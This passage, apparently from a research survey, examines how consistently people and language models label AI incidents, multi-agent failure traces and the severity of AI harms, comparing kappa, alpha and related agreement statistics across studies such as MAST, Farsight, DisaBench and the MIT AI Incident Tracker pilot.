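The last row of the table shows the prevalence effect, with the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa. The effect is stronger in a field that the researchers left out of their own table for this reason. The coders agreed on 97 of 98 sources (98.98 per cent), but kappa was about zero because nearly every source had the same label.

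These records are attacks described in research papers and security reports, and few are incidents with victims. But anyone building an incident database would face the same difficulty. If two editors search the same news archive and produce different lists, a high kappa for the incidents they share is little evidence that their databases would be similar.

### Failures of AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents can often read a trace, a log of everything the agents did during a task. A trace is much better evidence than a newspaper story, and each failed task has a clear beginning and end.

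MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is one of the taxonomies built from such traces. It covers teams of language-model agents and has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Its developers reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high for so many types. But they had refined the taxonomy through repeated agreement studies, so the kappa measures agreement among annotators who had worked through the difficult cases together, not among newcomers using only the written definitions.

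*MASIF* (2026) comes closest to a later relabelling of the MAST traces. It reused 1,048 of them but looked for different failures, which it calls implicit failures. A language model labelled the traces, and two people then checked a sample of 45 from the full collection, which also included newer traces. Both people reviewed 73 of the model's labels. Working independently, both kept the same 64 and disagreed about the other nine.

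The same two people also found 21 failures that the model had missed, but both found only five of them, which gives 10/26, or 0.38, on the measure of agreement for a single label. They agreed much less on these missed failures than on the labels they were shown, where they agreed on 88 per cent. *MASIF* examined a different kind of failure from MAST, so neither figure confirms or contradicts MAST's 0.88.

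In three other projects, people labelled agent failures from scratch or rechecked them independently. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), independent human annotators labelled samples of failures from the software platform GitHub (150 in all) and from published research. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified which agent was responsible for a failure and the step at which it started. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 failures using four categories that could be combined. For this last project, the table uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

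| Study | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Type of failure, GitHub | Kappa 0.65 |
| | Type of failure, published research | Kappa 0.72 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Which agent was responsible | Alpha 0.72 |
| | Which step started the failure | Alpha 0.64 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Kind of point in the run where the failure lay | Fleiss' kappa 0.81 |
| | Exact combination of the four categories | Fleiss' kappa 0.57 |
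| | Whether progress was repeated or stalled | Fleiss' kappa 0.37 |

Most of these values are close to those for the incidents involving children, even though the evidence here was better. A complete log shows what an agent did, but a labeller still has to decide which action mattered. If one agent misreads a file, a second fails to notice, and a third acts on the mistake, one labeller could blame the misreading and another the failure to check it.

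The lowest figure in the table is for a yes-or-no question about repeated or stalled progress. An agent that runs the same search twice might be stuck or might be checking its work, and annotators evidently judged such cases differently. All three annotators chose the same combination of categories for only 280 of the 536 failures. The final labels added 123 category decisions, 86 of them about repeated or stalled progress, which led the researchers to write an explicit rule for it.

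*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also shows how a published dataset can make annotators seem to agree more than they did at first. The annotators discussed each failure until they agreed, so every final label is unanimous. Only the alphas of 0.72 and 0.64, from their independent first round, show that they had disagreed.

Percentage agreement can also be high when reviewers are asked to approve existing labels. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of AI agents that diagnose faults in online services, two reviewers independently accepted or rejected 180 failure labels. They agreed 97.2 per cent of the time, but kappa was 0.53. These figures imply that the reviewers agreed on rejecting about three labels and disagreed about five, so they disagreed about more than half of the labels that at least one of them rejected.

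A reviewer who sees a plausible label may also accept it without considering what else would fit, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often reviewers would have chosen the same label themselves. In a better test from the same study, two of the researchers independently recoded 154 failed diagnoses and gave identical sets of codes to 144 (93.5 per cent). But they did this after the codebook had settled, so they already knew the categories well.

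### How agreement reaches 0.89 or 1.00

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for failures at Microsoft. Engineers assigned each of 156 serious incidents that affected services for running AI models between April and June 2025 to one of four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or operations.

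Two raters first labelled about a fifth of the incidents using a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each, and the researchers had a random 31 of the 156 labelled again. The researchers report agreement of about 90 per cent. Given how common each cause was, a kappa of 0.89 would correspond to about 29 matches out of 31, or 94 per cent, while 28 matches would give a kappa of about 0.83. A single incident therefore changes kappa by about 0.06, and the confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

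The engineers had several advantages over people who label incidents from the news. They could read internal logs and post-incident reports, and they didn't have to decide what counted as one incident or how severe it was, because the company's incident system already recorded both. They also chose among four broad causes, while MAST's annotators chose among 14 types, so they had fewer boundaries to disagree about. Having fewer options helps if they are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't guarantee agreement, as the yes-or-no question about stalled progress shows.

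A tie-break rule also helped. If an incident had several causes, engineers chose the one that appeared earliest in the written summary. Two people can apply this rule consistently without agreeing on which cause was most important, but the label then depends on the order of facts in the summary. The rule would work less well for public incidents, because one newspaper may begin with the model's mistake and another with the company's poor safeguards.

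In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), Bajaj sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, and an engineer at Meta independently labelled 20 of them. The engineer saw the class definitions and incident descriptions, but not Bajaj's labels. The two agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00).

Bajaj's paper cites the engineer's own research on AI failures and discloses the connection, so the engineer was not a complete outsider. The incident descriptions may also have made the task easier. In a borderline case involving a Waymo car, both labellers chose "evaluation" because the description named a gap in the evaluation data as the cause. Bajaj also wrote a keyword program that reproduced 49 of the 50 labels from the titles and descriptions. This is not a test of the program, because Bajaj had developed the keywords on the same incidents, but it suggests that the descriptions contained strong clues.

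The engineer flagged four incidents as ambiguous but chose the same class as Bajaj for all four. Two of them involved invented legal advice or citations, which could count as a fault in the model's output or as a safety and compliance failure. Both labellers classified these two by their legal consequences. Their agreement is some evidence that the definitions work for difficult cases, but four cases is a very small sample.

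Small samples make very high kappa values more likely to arise by luck, although they do not raise kappa on average. Two labellers who would agree on 90 per cent of all incidents have about a one-in-eight chance of agreeing on all 20 in a sample. Agreement on all 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 86 per cent, which would give a kappa of about 0.82. That would still be high, but it would apply to two specialists reading prepared descriptions, who did not have to find the incidents or decide where each one ended.

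## Rating experiments on the severity of AI harms

In the studies of AI incidents, most coders labeled incidents by kind of harm, attack or cause. Researchers have measured agreement on severity mainly with other material, such as imagined harms from a product, requests to chatbots, and the chatbots' answers. Agreement ranged from almost none to nearly perfect.

### Imagined harms

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that helps people who build applications on language models think about what could go wrong. To test it, the researchers asked 42 employees of a technology company to imagine harms from four AI features, including an email summariser and a maths tutor. They came up with 895 different harms, some with the help of AI suggestions. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, then rated the harms.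 Three randomly assigned raters scored each harm on a four-point scale for how strongly they agreed that "This harm will severely impact this stakeholder". They rated likelihood in the same way.

The average quadratic weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood. For severity, seven of the 21 pairs agreed less than expected by chance. The best pair reached 0.31, the same as the two expert reviewers in the MIT pilot.

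Wang and colleagues published the ratings for a random sample of 84 harms. All three raters gave the same severity rating to only nine of them. The ratings spanned two neighbouring levels for 41 harms, three levels for 24, and the full scale for the other ten. One of those ten, damage to journalists' reputations from a faulty summary, got a 1, a 3 and a 4. About three-quarters of all the ratings were a 2 or a 3. Kappa is therefore low partly because few of the harms seemed trivial or extreme, so the raters had to make fine distinctions.

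The sample also suggests that raters mixed up severity and likelihood. It contains 28 severity ratings of 1, and in 24 of them the same rater seems to have given the harm a 1 for likelihood too. For example, one rater gave the lowest score on both scales to an imagined harm in which police use a toxicity classifier to look for terrorists and unfairly target people it has misclassified. This may well be unlikely, but it would be severe for anyone it happened to.

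Averaging several raters' scores usually makes them more reliable, but it helps little when agreement starts this low. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a projected reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23, compared with 0.85 for the hospital scale for adverse events. Wang and colleagues found that Farsight helped people imagine more harms but did not significantly change the average severity of those harms. With ratings this noisy, they could have missed a real difference.

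### Different scores, same ranking

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied how language models respond to questions about disability. Four annotators, whose experience included limited mobility, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision, rated 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They also rated three aspects of severity as mild, moderate or severe: how quickly someone would need to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the three aspects of severity.

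The annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Alpha falls when annotators rate at different levels, even if they put the prompts in the same order. For example, if one annotator rates three prompts 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their rankings match but alpha is 0. Each category also contained at least ten prompts, so disagreements over single prompts partly cancelled out. The ratings are therefore a good guide to which categories these annotators considered worst, but not to whether a particular prompt is "severe".

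Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical rankings, unless the effect was small or applied to types of disability rather than types of harm.

The annotators agreed less about the models' answers. Two of them labelled each of 525 answers as harmful or safe, with an average kappa of 0.31. They both called 67 answers harmful and disagreed about 143, so agreement for the label "harmful" was only 0.48. The harm rate was 17.5 per cent among the undisputed answers, and 23.6 per cent among all answers once a fifth person had settled the disputes. A different adjudicator could easily have produced a different rate. This one was an expert in testing AI systems but had no personal experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators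 with relevant experience.

Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was lowest for pity (kappa 0.09) and for erasure, or ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people disagree about these harms and that vague guidelines were not the problem, because the same guidelines produced agreement on clear-cut cases. But the guidelines could have been precise about physical injury and still vague about pity. The samples were small, with 33 answers for pity and 30 for erasure.

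### Two coefficients for the same ratings

Agreement was much higher in a study of models that accept both text and images. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had professional testers write 726 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from four models. Seventeen trained annotators, who did not know which model had produced each answer, rated the 2,904 answers on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", with a short definition for each level. Alpha was about 0.80, which meets Krippendorff's standard for reliable data.

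In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), 12 annotators rated answers from four newer models to the same prompts. The paper gives two coefficients for each of the eight models, alpha and Gwet's AC2, which is designed for skewed ratings. The refusals column shows the share of ratings in which the annotator marked the answer as a standard refusal, such as "I can't help with that". Those ratings also count as "not at all harmful".

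| Model | Rated "not at all harmful" | Marked as a refusal | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 63% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 40% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 31% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 13% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | Under 1% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

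For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratings appear too unreliable to use when measured by alpha, but AC2 suggests almost perfect agreement. The coefficients differ because when nearly everyone uses the same label, most of the matches count as chance under alpha but not under Gwet's method. In the rare-severe sample of 100 invented incidents, Cohen's kappa was 0.11, while AC1, the version of Gwet's coefficient for unordered labels, was 0.80 because its estimate of chance agreement was only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

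Both coefficients are correct. Two annotators usually gave Claude's answers similar ratings, mostly because they considered the answers harmless, so AC2 is high. Alpha is low because they did not agree well about which answers were worse than others. As with kappa in the rare-severe sample, the lower figure matters more to anyone looking for harmful cases.

Skewed ratings can't fully explain the low alphas, because annotators rated the same share of GPT-4o's answers harmless and its alpha is 0.94. Refusals may matter more. The three models with the most refusals also have the three highest alphas, probably because a refusal is easy to rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom refused outright, so annotators had to decide whether an answer that engaged with a bad request was harmless or mildly harmful. Ford and colleagues found that annotators disagreed most often between those two levels. Van Doren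 and Ford had instead attributed the low agreement about Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its frequent refusals, but in the later counts GPT-4o refused far more often.

The overall alpha of 0.80 in the first study also depends on the mix of models. It combines ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose answers annotators mostly considered harmless, with ratings of Pixtral 12B, 22 per cent of which were "extremely harmful". Annotators can easily agree on differences this large. When calculated separately for each of the four models, alpha ranges from 0.28 to 0.94.

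In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbots' replies by their potential for harm. Their agreement varied between aspects of a reply, and the estimates of agreement on single aspects had wide margins of error because the ratings were so skewed.

### Clinicians and the WHO scale

The highest agreement on severity comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether AI models repeat doctors' bad suggestions. A medical student wrote 259 misguided next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose for 61 published medical cases. The researchers later counted how often AI models repeated them. The severity ratings therefore concern advice that AI could pass on, not advice that AI had invented.

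A clinician rated how much each step could harm the patient on the World Health Organization's scale (none, mild, moderate, severe or death). A second clinician independently rated 114 of the steps. The two clinicians agreed on 78 per cent of these, with a kappa of 0.72. Quadratic weighted kappa was higher, at 0.88, because most of their disagreements were small. The equivalent figure for the imagined harms in *Farsight* was 0.09.

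The clinicians had several advantages over the *Farsight* raters. The WHO scale defines severe harm by its consequences, such as the need for a life-saving intervention or a shorter life expectancy. The first clinician, at least, had read the full case record and knew what was wrong with the patient, which makes it easier to judge how much harm a delay or an unnecessary operation would cause. The steps also varied widely in severity. But there were only two raters, so the result may not hold for clinicians with different training.

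When the two clinicians disagreed, Lopez and colleagues used the more severe rating. This rule is cautious, but it could apply only to the 114 steps with two ratings. The other 145 had one rating each, so a step rated by two clinicians was more likely to end up in a higher category than an equally dangerous step rated by one.

Psychiatrists can disagree widely even when they have similar training and the same instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-generated responses about mental health on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, was only 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most.

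More specific criteria may help raters agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports "substantial agreement" among people who judged responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but the raters do not seem to have been clinicians, since the paper lists expert raters as a future improvement. Their agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but their judgments might still differ from a psychiatrist's.

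### Where raters diverge most

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, collected enough ratings to show how disagreement varies with severity. They had 100 people, recruited online, each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The scale gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of 100. A language model had written the prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, from 0 to 1. The researchers chose many borderline cases, so 64 per cent of the prompts were at levels 0.4 to 0.6.

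Ratings varied most for prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Some readers will assume the question comes from a student writing an essay, while others will assume it comes from a person in danger.

This pattern arises partly because ratings can't go below 0 or above 100, which leaves them less room to vary near the ends. If the average rating is 10, the standard deviation can be at most 30, but if the average is 50, it can be as high as 50. There were also very few prompts at the extremes. Still, the result fits *Paved with True Intents* (2026), in which people rated 225 prompts on a four-point scale of harm. The prompts came from cases that an automated safety filter got wrong. Kappa was only 0.55 even after the researchers reduced the scale to two classes, and most disagreements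 on the original scale were between neighbouring levels.

Borderline cases are rarer in ordinary data than in these two studies, so raters should agree more often on ordinary data. But any rule that depends on a severity threshold will be hardest to apply to cases near the threshold.

### Why raters disagree

People disagree partly because they attach different meanings to the same word. The *Farsight* raters had no definition of "severely", so each had to decide how bad a harm must be to count. They also rated how strongly they agreed with a statement, so a rater who was certain a harm was moderately severe and one who suspected it was catastrophic could both have chosen "agree".

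Imagined harms are also difficult to rate because raters have to fill in the story themselves. When *Farsight* suggested that a human resources department might use the toxicity classifier on job applicants, some participants pictured it searching applicants' social media posts, while another thought it could only check cover letters. The same description led them to imagine different harms. A detailed report of a real incident settles many such questions. Ratings of prompts have a similar weakness, since a dangerous request may get a harmless answer. In *DisaBench*, the rated severity of a prompt explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in whether the answer was harmful.

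Raters also have to compare harms that have no common unit, which is why Kim and colleagues kept their three aspects of severity separate. Dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, and denying someone the right to vote may pose no immediate physical danger. To put both on a single scale, each rater has to decide how a lost right compares with an injury. In *PluriHarms*, people tended to rate prompts involving self-harm, crime or harm to children higher than those involving psychological or social harm. A single severity scale may therefore rank intangible harms low even when the raters agree.

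A rater's background matters too, but its measured effect is small. Li and colleagues found that people who had more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. These and other personal traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits, whereas features of the prompts explained 27 per cent.

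### Error or information

Some researchers treat conflicting ratings as mistakes to reduce through better definitions and training. Others see them as evidence that people have different values, which a single score would hide.

It is easiest to justify treating disagreement as error when a written definition settles the question. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared the labels of three people with those of three language models that had read the same detailed rules. The models were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories tested. The researchers then examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models about a user's intent, and found two kinds of mistake that the people made repeatedly. The researchers thought better training would probably reduce one kind. These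 repeated mistakes are good evidence that some disagreement has nothing to do with values, although the models' unanimity alone does not prove the people wrong.

It would also be unfair if two companies caused the same harm but received different severity scores because different people rated the harm. The traits measured in *PluriHarms* explain so little of the variation in ratings that it would be a mistake to assume most disagreement reflects a considered view of what matters.

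*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* reports that psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers traced the differences to the clinical framework each psychiatrist used. If one psychiatrist considers a reply cautious and another considers it cold, adding more psychiatrists will make the average more precise but won't settle which of them is right.

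An average can also hide the best-informed rating. Suppose ten people rate a fault that makes an app unusable with a screen reader. Nine give it a 1, and the only one who uses a screen reader gives it a 5. The average is 1.4, so the fault looks trivial. Wang and colleagues similarly argue from their own low kappas that more or better raters would not solve the problem, and that people an application could affect should help assess its harms.

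*PluriHarms* provides some evidence that the differences between people are stable. Safety models predicted the ratings better when adapted to individual raters, which would not happen if the disagreement were entirely random. But a habit of choosing high or low numbers would also make a person's ratings easier to predict, and it need not reflect their values. Such habits could also explain the gaps between the psychiatrists' averages.

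Checking whether each rater gives the same case the same score twice (intra-rater agreement) would help separate settled views from careless answers. Raters could also discuss the facts of a case and the wording of the scale before scoring it again. If they then agree, the original disagreement was probably a misunderstanding, although people sometimes give way to a confident colleague without changing their minds. Any remaining disagreement that raters can explain is probably about values.

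How to treat disagreement between raters depends on what the score is for. An official deciding whether an incident crosses a reporting threshold needs a single answer, as does an engineer choosing which fault to fix first. For these uses, it makes sense to treat disagreement as error and to define severity levels by facts such as deaths or money lost. This makes scoring more consistent, but someone still has to decide how much discrimination is as serious as a broken leg. The scale's designers should make that decision openly, so that people can debate it, instead of leaving it to each rater.

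A company testing a chatbot for disabled users, or a regulator deciding which harms a scale should include, can learn more from the disagreement between raters, so it should keep the individual ratings and record which raters have experience of the harm in question. A researcher who only wants to know which categories of harm people consider worst may not need to resolve the disagreement, since the *DisaBench* annotators ranked the categories in nearly the same order despite their different scores.

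A public database serves all these readers, so it could publish a single score for people who need to sort incidents, along with the separate ratings behind it. Readers could then distinguish an incident that three raters scored 3, 3 and 3 from one that they scored 1, 3 and 5, even though both average 3.

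## Language models tested against human labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model, rather than several human raters, to label each of its roughly 1,600 incidents. Its developers have compared models with two expert reviewers on ten of those incidents. Other incident datasets use models similarly, so agreement between people has become the standard for judging a model's labels.

### How the tracker labels an incident

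Mylius described the original process in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarised the press reports, listed the harms and chose the risk categories. In a separate step, it rated severity from structured information about the harms, without the reports' commentary, which had contributed to mistakes. This should keep an article's indignant tone from raising the score, but a harm missed in the first step is unlikely to be rated properly in the second.

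Informal spot-checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had at least one severity rating that differed from a person's by one or two points. These differences were more common for harms judged from a description than for harms with a number attached, such as a sum of money. Each incident had ten severity ratings, so the share of all ratings that differed could be much lower than 20 per cent.

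### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative followed this with a more formal test. It picked one incident from each of the seven domains in its risk taxonomy and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports. They followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside knowledge.

The reviewers classified each incident by severity of harm, domain, subdomain, cause and EU AI Act risk level (from minimal to unacceptable). Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. The Initiative suggests that incomplete reports, the need for judgement and differences in the reviewers' experience all contributed to the disagreement.

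The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. The Initiative compared these with labels from eight models: four versions of Claude (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5), Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. In the table, "baseline" means the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion.

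| Taxonomy | Ratings | Measure | Models' results with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa | Several beat the baseline, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa | Well below the baseline overall, with four models below zero |
| Cause | 30 | Exact match | All eight comfortably beat the baseline |
| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most were near the baseline, and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
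| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Those below the baseline missed it by about one incident |

Four models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had a negative kappa on the EU risk level, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The models had trouble telling the Act's risk levels apart, but their errors did not lean strongly in one direction. Across all models and prompts, 43 per cent of the wrong ratings were too high and 57 per cent were too low.

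To fix this, the Initiative had Opus 4.6 propose five clarifications to the prompt after reading the models' explanations for their EU ratings, especially those that differed from the consensus. The researchers tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

### Whether "comparable" is justified

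On the tracker's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". It cautions on another page, *How is AI harming us?*, that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". The pilot supports the first statement only in a narrow sense.

The human baseline for severity was an agreement score of 0.31, so a model that scored 0.35 would match it. A model that scored 0.50 on the EU risk level would fall short, because the reviewers agreed more on that question. A model that "matched the human baseline on all five taxonomies" therefore did not necessarily do equally well on all five. The Initiative's report also concludes that models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but the pilot measured agreement, and two reviewers who often disagree cannot both be accurate.

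The comparison also favours the models, because it measures how often a model agrees with the reviewers' consensus but how often the reviewers agree with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent. Two reviewers will agree on 68 per cent of incidents, because both will be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. If their discussion always settles disagreements correctly, the consensus will be right on 96 per cent of incidents. A model that is right on only 70 per cent will then match the consensus on about 68 per cent. It will seem as good as the reviewers, although it is wrong on 30 per cent of incidents and each reviewer is wrong on 20 per cent.

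Comparing each reviewer with the consensus would favor the reviewers, since they helped write it. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer's original labels.

The result after the prompt revisions is weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications after reading about disagreements on ten incidents, and the Initiative then tested them on the same ten. Trying several prompts also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If six prompts each had a true accuracy of 60 per cent and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get eight or more of the ten incidents right would be about two in three. Versions of one prompt tend to produce similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but ten incidents are too few to rule out a lucky result. The Initiative recognises the problem and plans to hold back a set of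 human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

The low human figure for severity also needs careful reading because the 100 ratings cover ten types of harm for each of ten incidents, and most incidents cause only a few types. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker's data have a rating of 1 (negligible) for direct financial harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative noted that an older version of the tracker showed only one incident above that level for direct environmental damage.

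If the pilot's ratings were similarly skewed, the prevalence effect could have lowered kappa. For example, if 90 of each reviewer's 100 ratings were 1s and the other ten were 3s, and both gave a 3 to the same harm only four times, they would agree on 88 per cent of the ratings, but weighted kappa would be 0.33. They would disagree about most of the harms that either of them considered substantial.

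Two raters who both give a 1 may still disagree about whether there was any harm, because 1, the lowest level, covers both no harm and minor harm.

The Initiative acknowledges that ten incidents can show little. On the taxonomies with one rating per incident, a single changed label moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points, so the Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. Severity has more ratings, but ten judgments about one incident are less informative than judgments about ten different incidents. The pilot also tested ratings for only the original ten types of harm, not the three since added to the tracker.

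The Initiative plans to run a study with more incidents, then relabel the whole database with an updated model and prompt. It also suggests using more reviewers per incident and having models score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. Scoring every category would suit incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, which could fit several subdomains.

### Counting the model as one more rater

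In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches incident databases for cases that fit a precise question, such as how many incidents with autonomous vehicles involved injury or property damage. Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether each incident involves the kind of subject and the kind of harmful event that the question specifies. An incident that meets both conditions is a "full match". The researchers avoided comparing the model's labels with a consensus.

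Three people labelled a sample of incidents for the vehicle question, and four did so for a question about chatbots and self-harm. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between every two people and between the model and each person. The table gives the averages.

| Question | Judgement | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
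| | Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| | Right event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| | Right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| | Right event | 0.87 | 0.83 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But it did much worse than people at deciding whether a vehicle incident involved the right event. An overall score can therefore be high even when one of the judgments behind it is unreliable.

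One person's full-match labels for the chatbot question agreed perfectly with the model's, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect this person may have seen the model's answers. Without that pair, the model's average agreement falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the human figure. The researchers call the exercise a sanity check because so few pairs cannot show that the model is equivalent to a person. They also ran the model only once.

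The tool also estimates how many times the harm occurred in each incident, but the researchers report no agreement figures for those estimates, which can matter more than the labels. For 2025, the model found 12 full matches on chatbots and self-harm, six of them about individual people, and estimated that the 12 together involved between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

### Who sees the model's answer first

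In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT agreed with people less than people agreed with each other when tagging AI security incidents. Three of the researchers tagged five incidents using a taxonomy the team had developed. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tags two coders share divided by the number of different tags either used. The average was 0.71 between people and about 0.55 between ChatGPT and people. The researchers concluded that models should only support human annotators. Their pilot work had begun by early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 0.55 may be a poor guide to current ones.

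Other studies report better results, but some of them asked people to check the model's labels, which is easier than labelling from scratch. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in each incident. Two researchers then independently recorded whether they agreed with its answers for 100 incidents, and the kappa between them was 0.89. The model's kappa with their consensus was 0.76, which rose to 0.97 after the researchers refined the prompt and ran it on the same 100 incidents. The sample was ten times the size of the MIT pilot's, but this test also does not show how the refined prompt would perform on other incidents.

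People can disagree even when they only have to check labels. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a model labelled Reddit posts about AI harms, and two researchers judged whether all, some or none of its labels for each of 60 posts were correct. They gave the same answer for 71.7 per cent of the posts. They then reached a consensus that 89.2 per cent of the model's labels were correct. This figure measures precision, which does not count harms the model failed to label, so a model could score well by labelling only the obvious ones.

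Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, made it harder for the models to influence the human reviewer. They had three models vote on which of 20 security risk categories, if any, each of 6,639 incidents belonged to. For 1,200 incidents, a reviewer first labelled the incident from its text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The votes could still have swayed some of these final decisions.

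The models' precision also varied widely by category. Their labels were right 93 per cent of the time for prompt injection, but only 31 per cent for "hidden context exposure" and 13 per cent for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text. The first two categories overlap in practice, because attackers often expose a system's hidden instructions in order to write a better prompt injection. The 323 separate hand checks of precision covered only security reports and none of the 342 news-based incidents of AI harm, which are closer to those in the AIID. When the researchers used the same taxonomy to classify 46 incidents that another group had already labelled, they reproduced only 26 per cent of that group's labels.

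Tests of severity scores are rarer. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a model to score the severity of harm in conversations between a client and an AI counsellor. Two experts, who did not see the scores, labelled 100 of the conversations as either harmful or not harmful. When a score of 2 or more was counted as harmful, the model agreed with the experts on 78 to 87 per cent of conversations, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Because the experts did not rate severity, the test cannot show whether the model distinguishes a 2 from a 5.

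Some tests give no figure for agreement between people. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to record how organisations had tried to make amends after AI incidents and who was responsible for doing so. Compared with human annotations of 200 incidents, the model was 87 per cent accurate on the actions and 79 per cent on who was responsible. Without knowing how often two annotators would agree, readers cannot tell whether the 21 per cent of mismatches on responsibility are mostly the model's mistakes or cases that people would also dispute.

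### Repeating an answer and getting it right

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some researchers run a model several times and keep the most common answer. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify each of 869 incidents from the AIID three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice.

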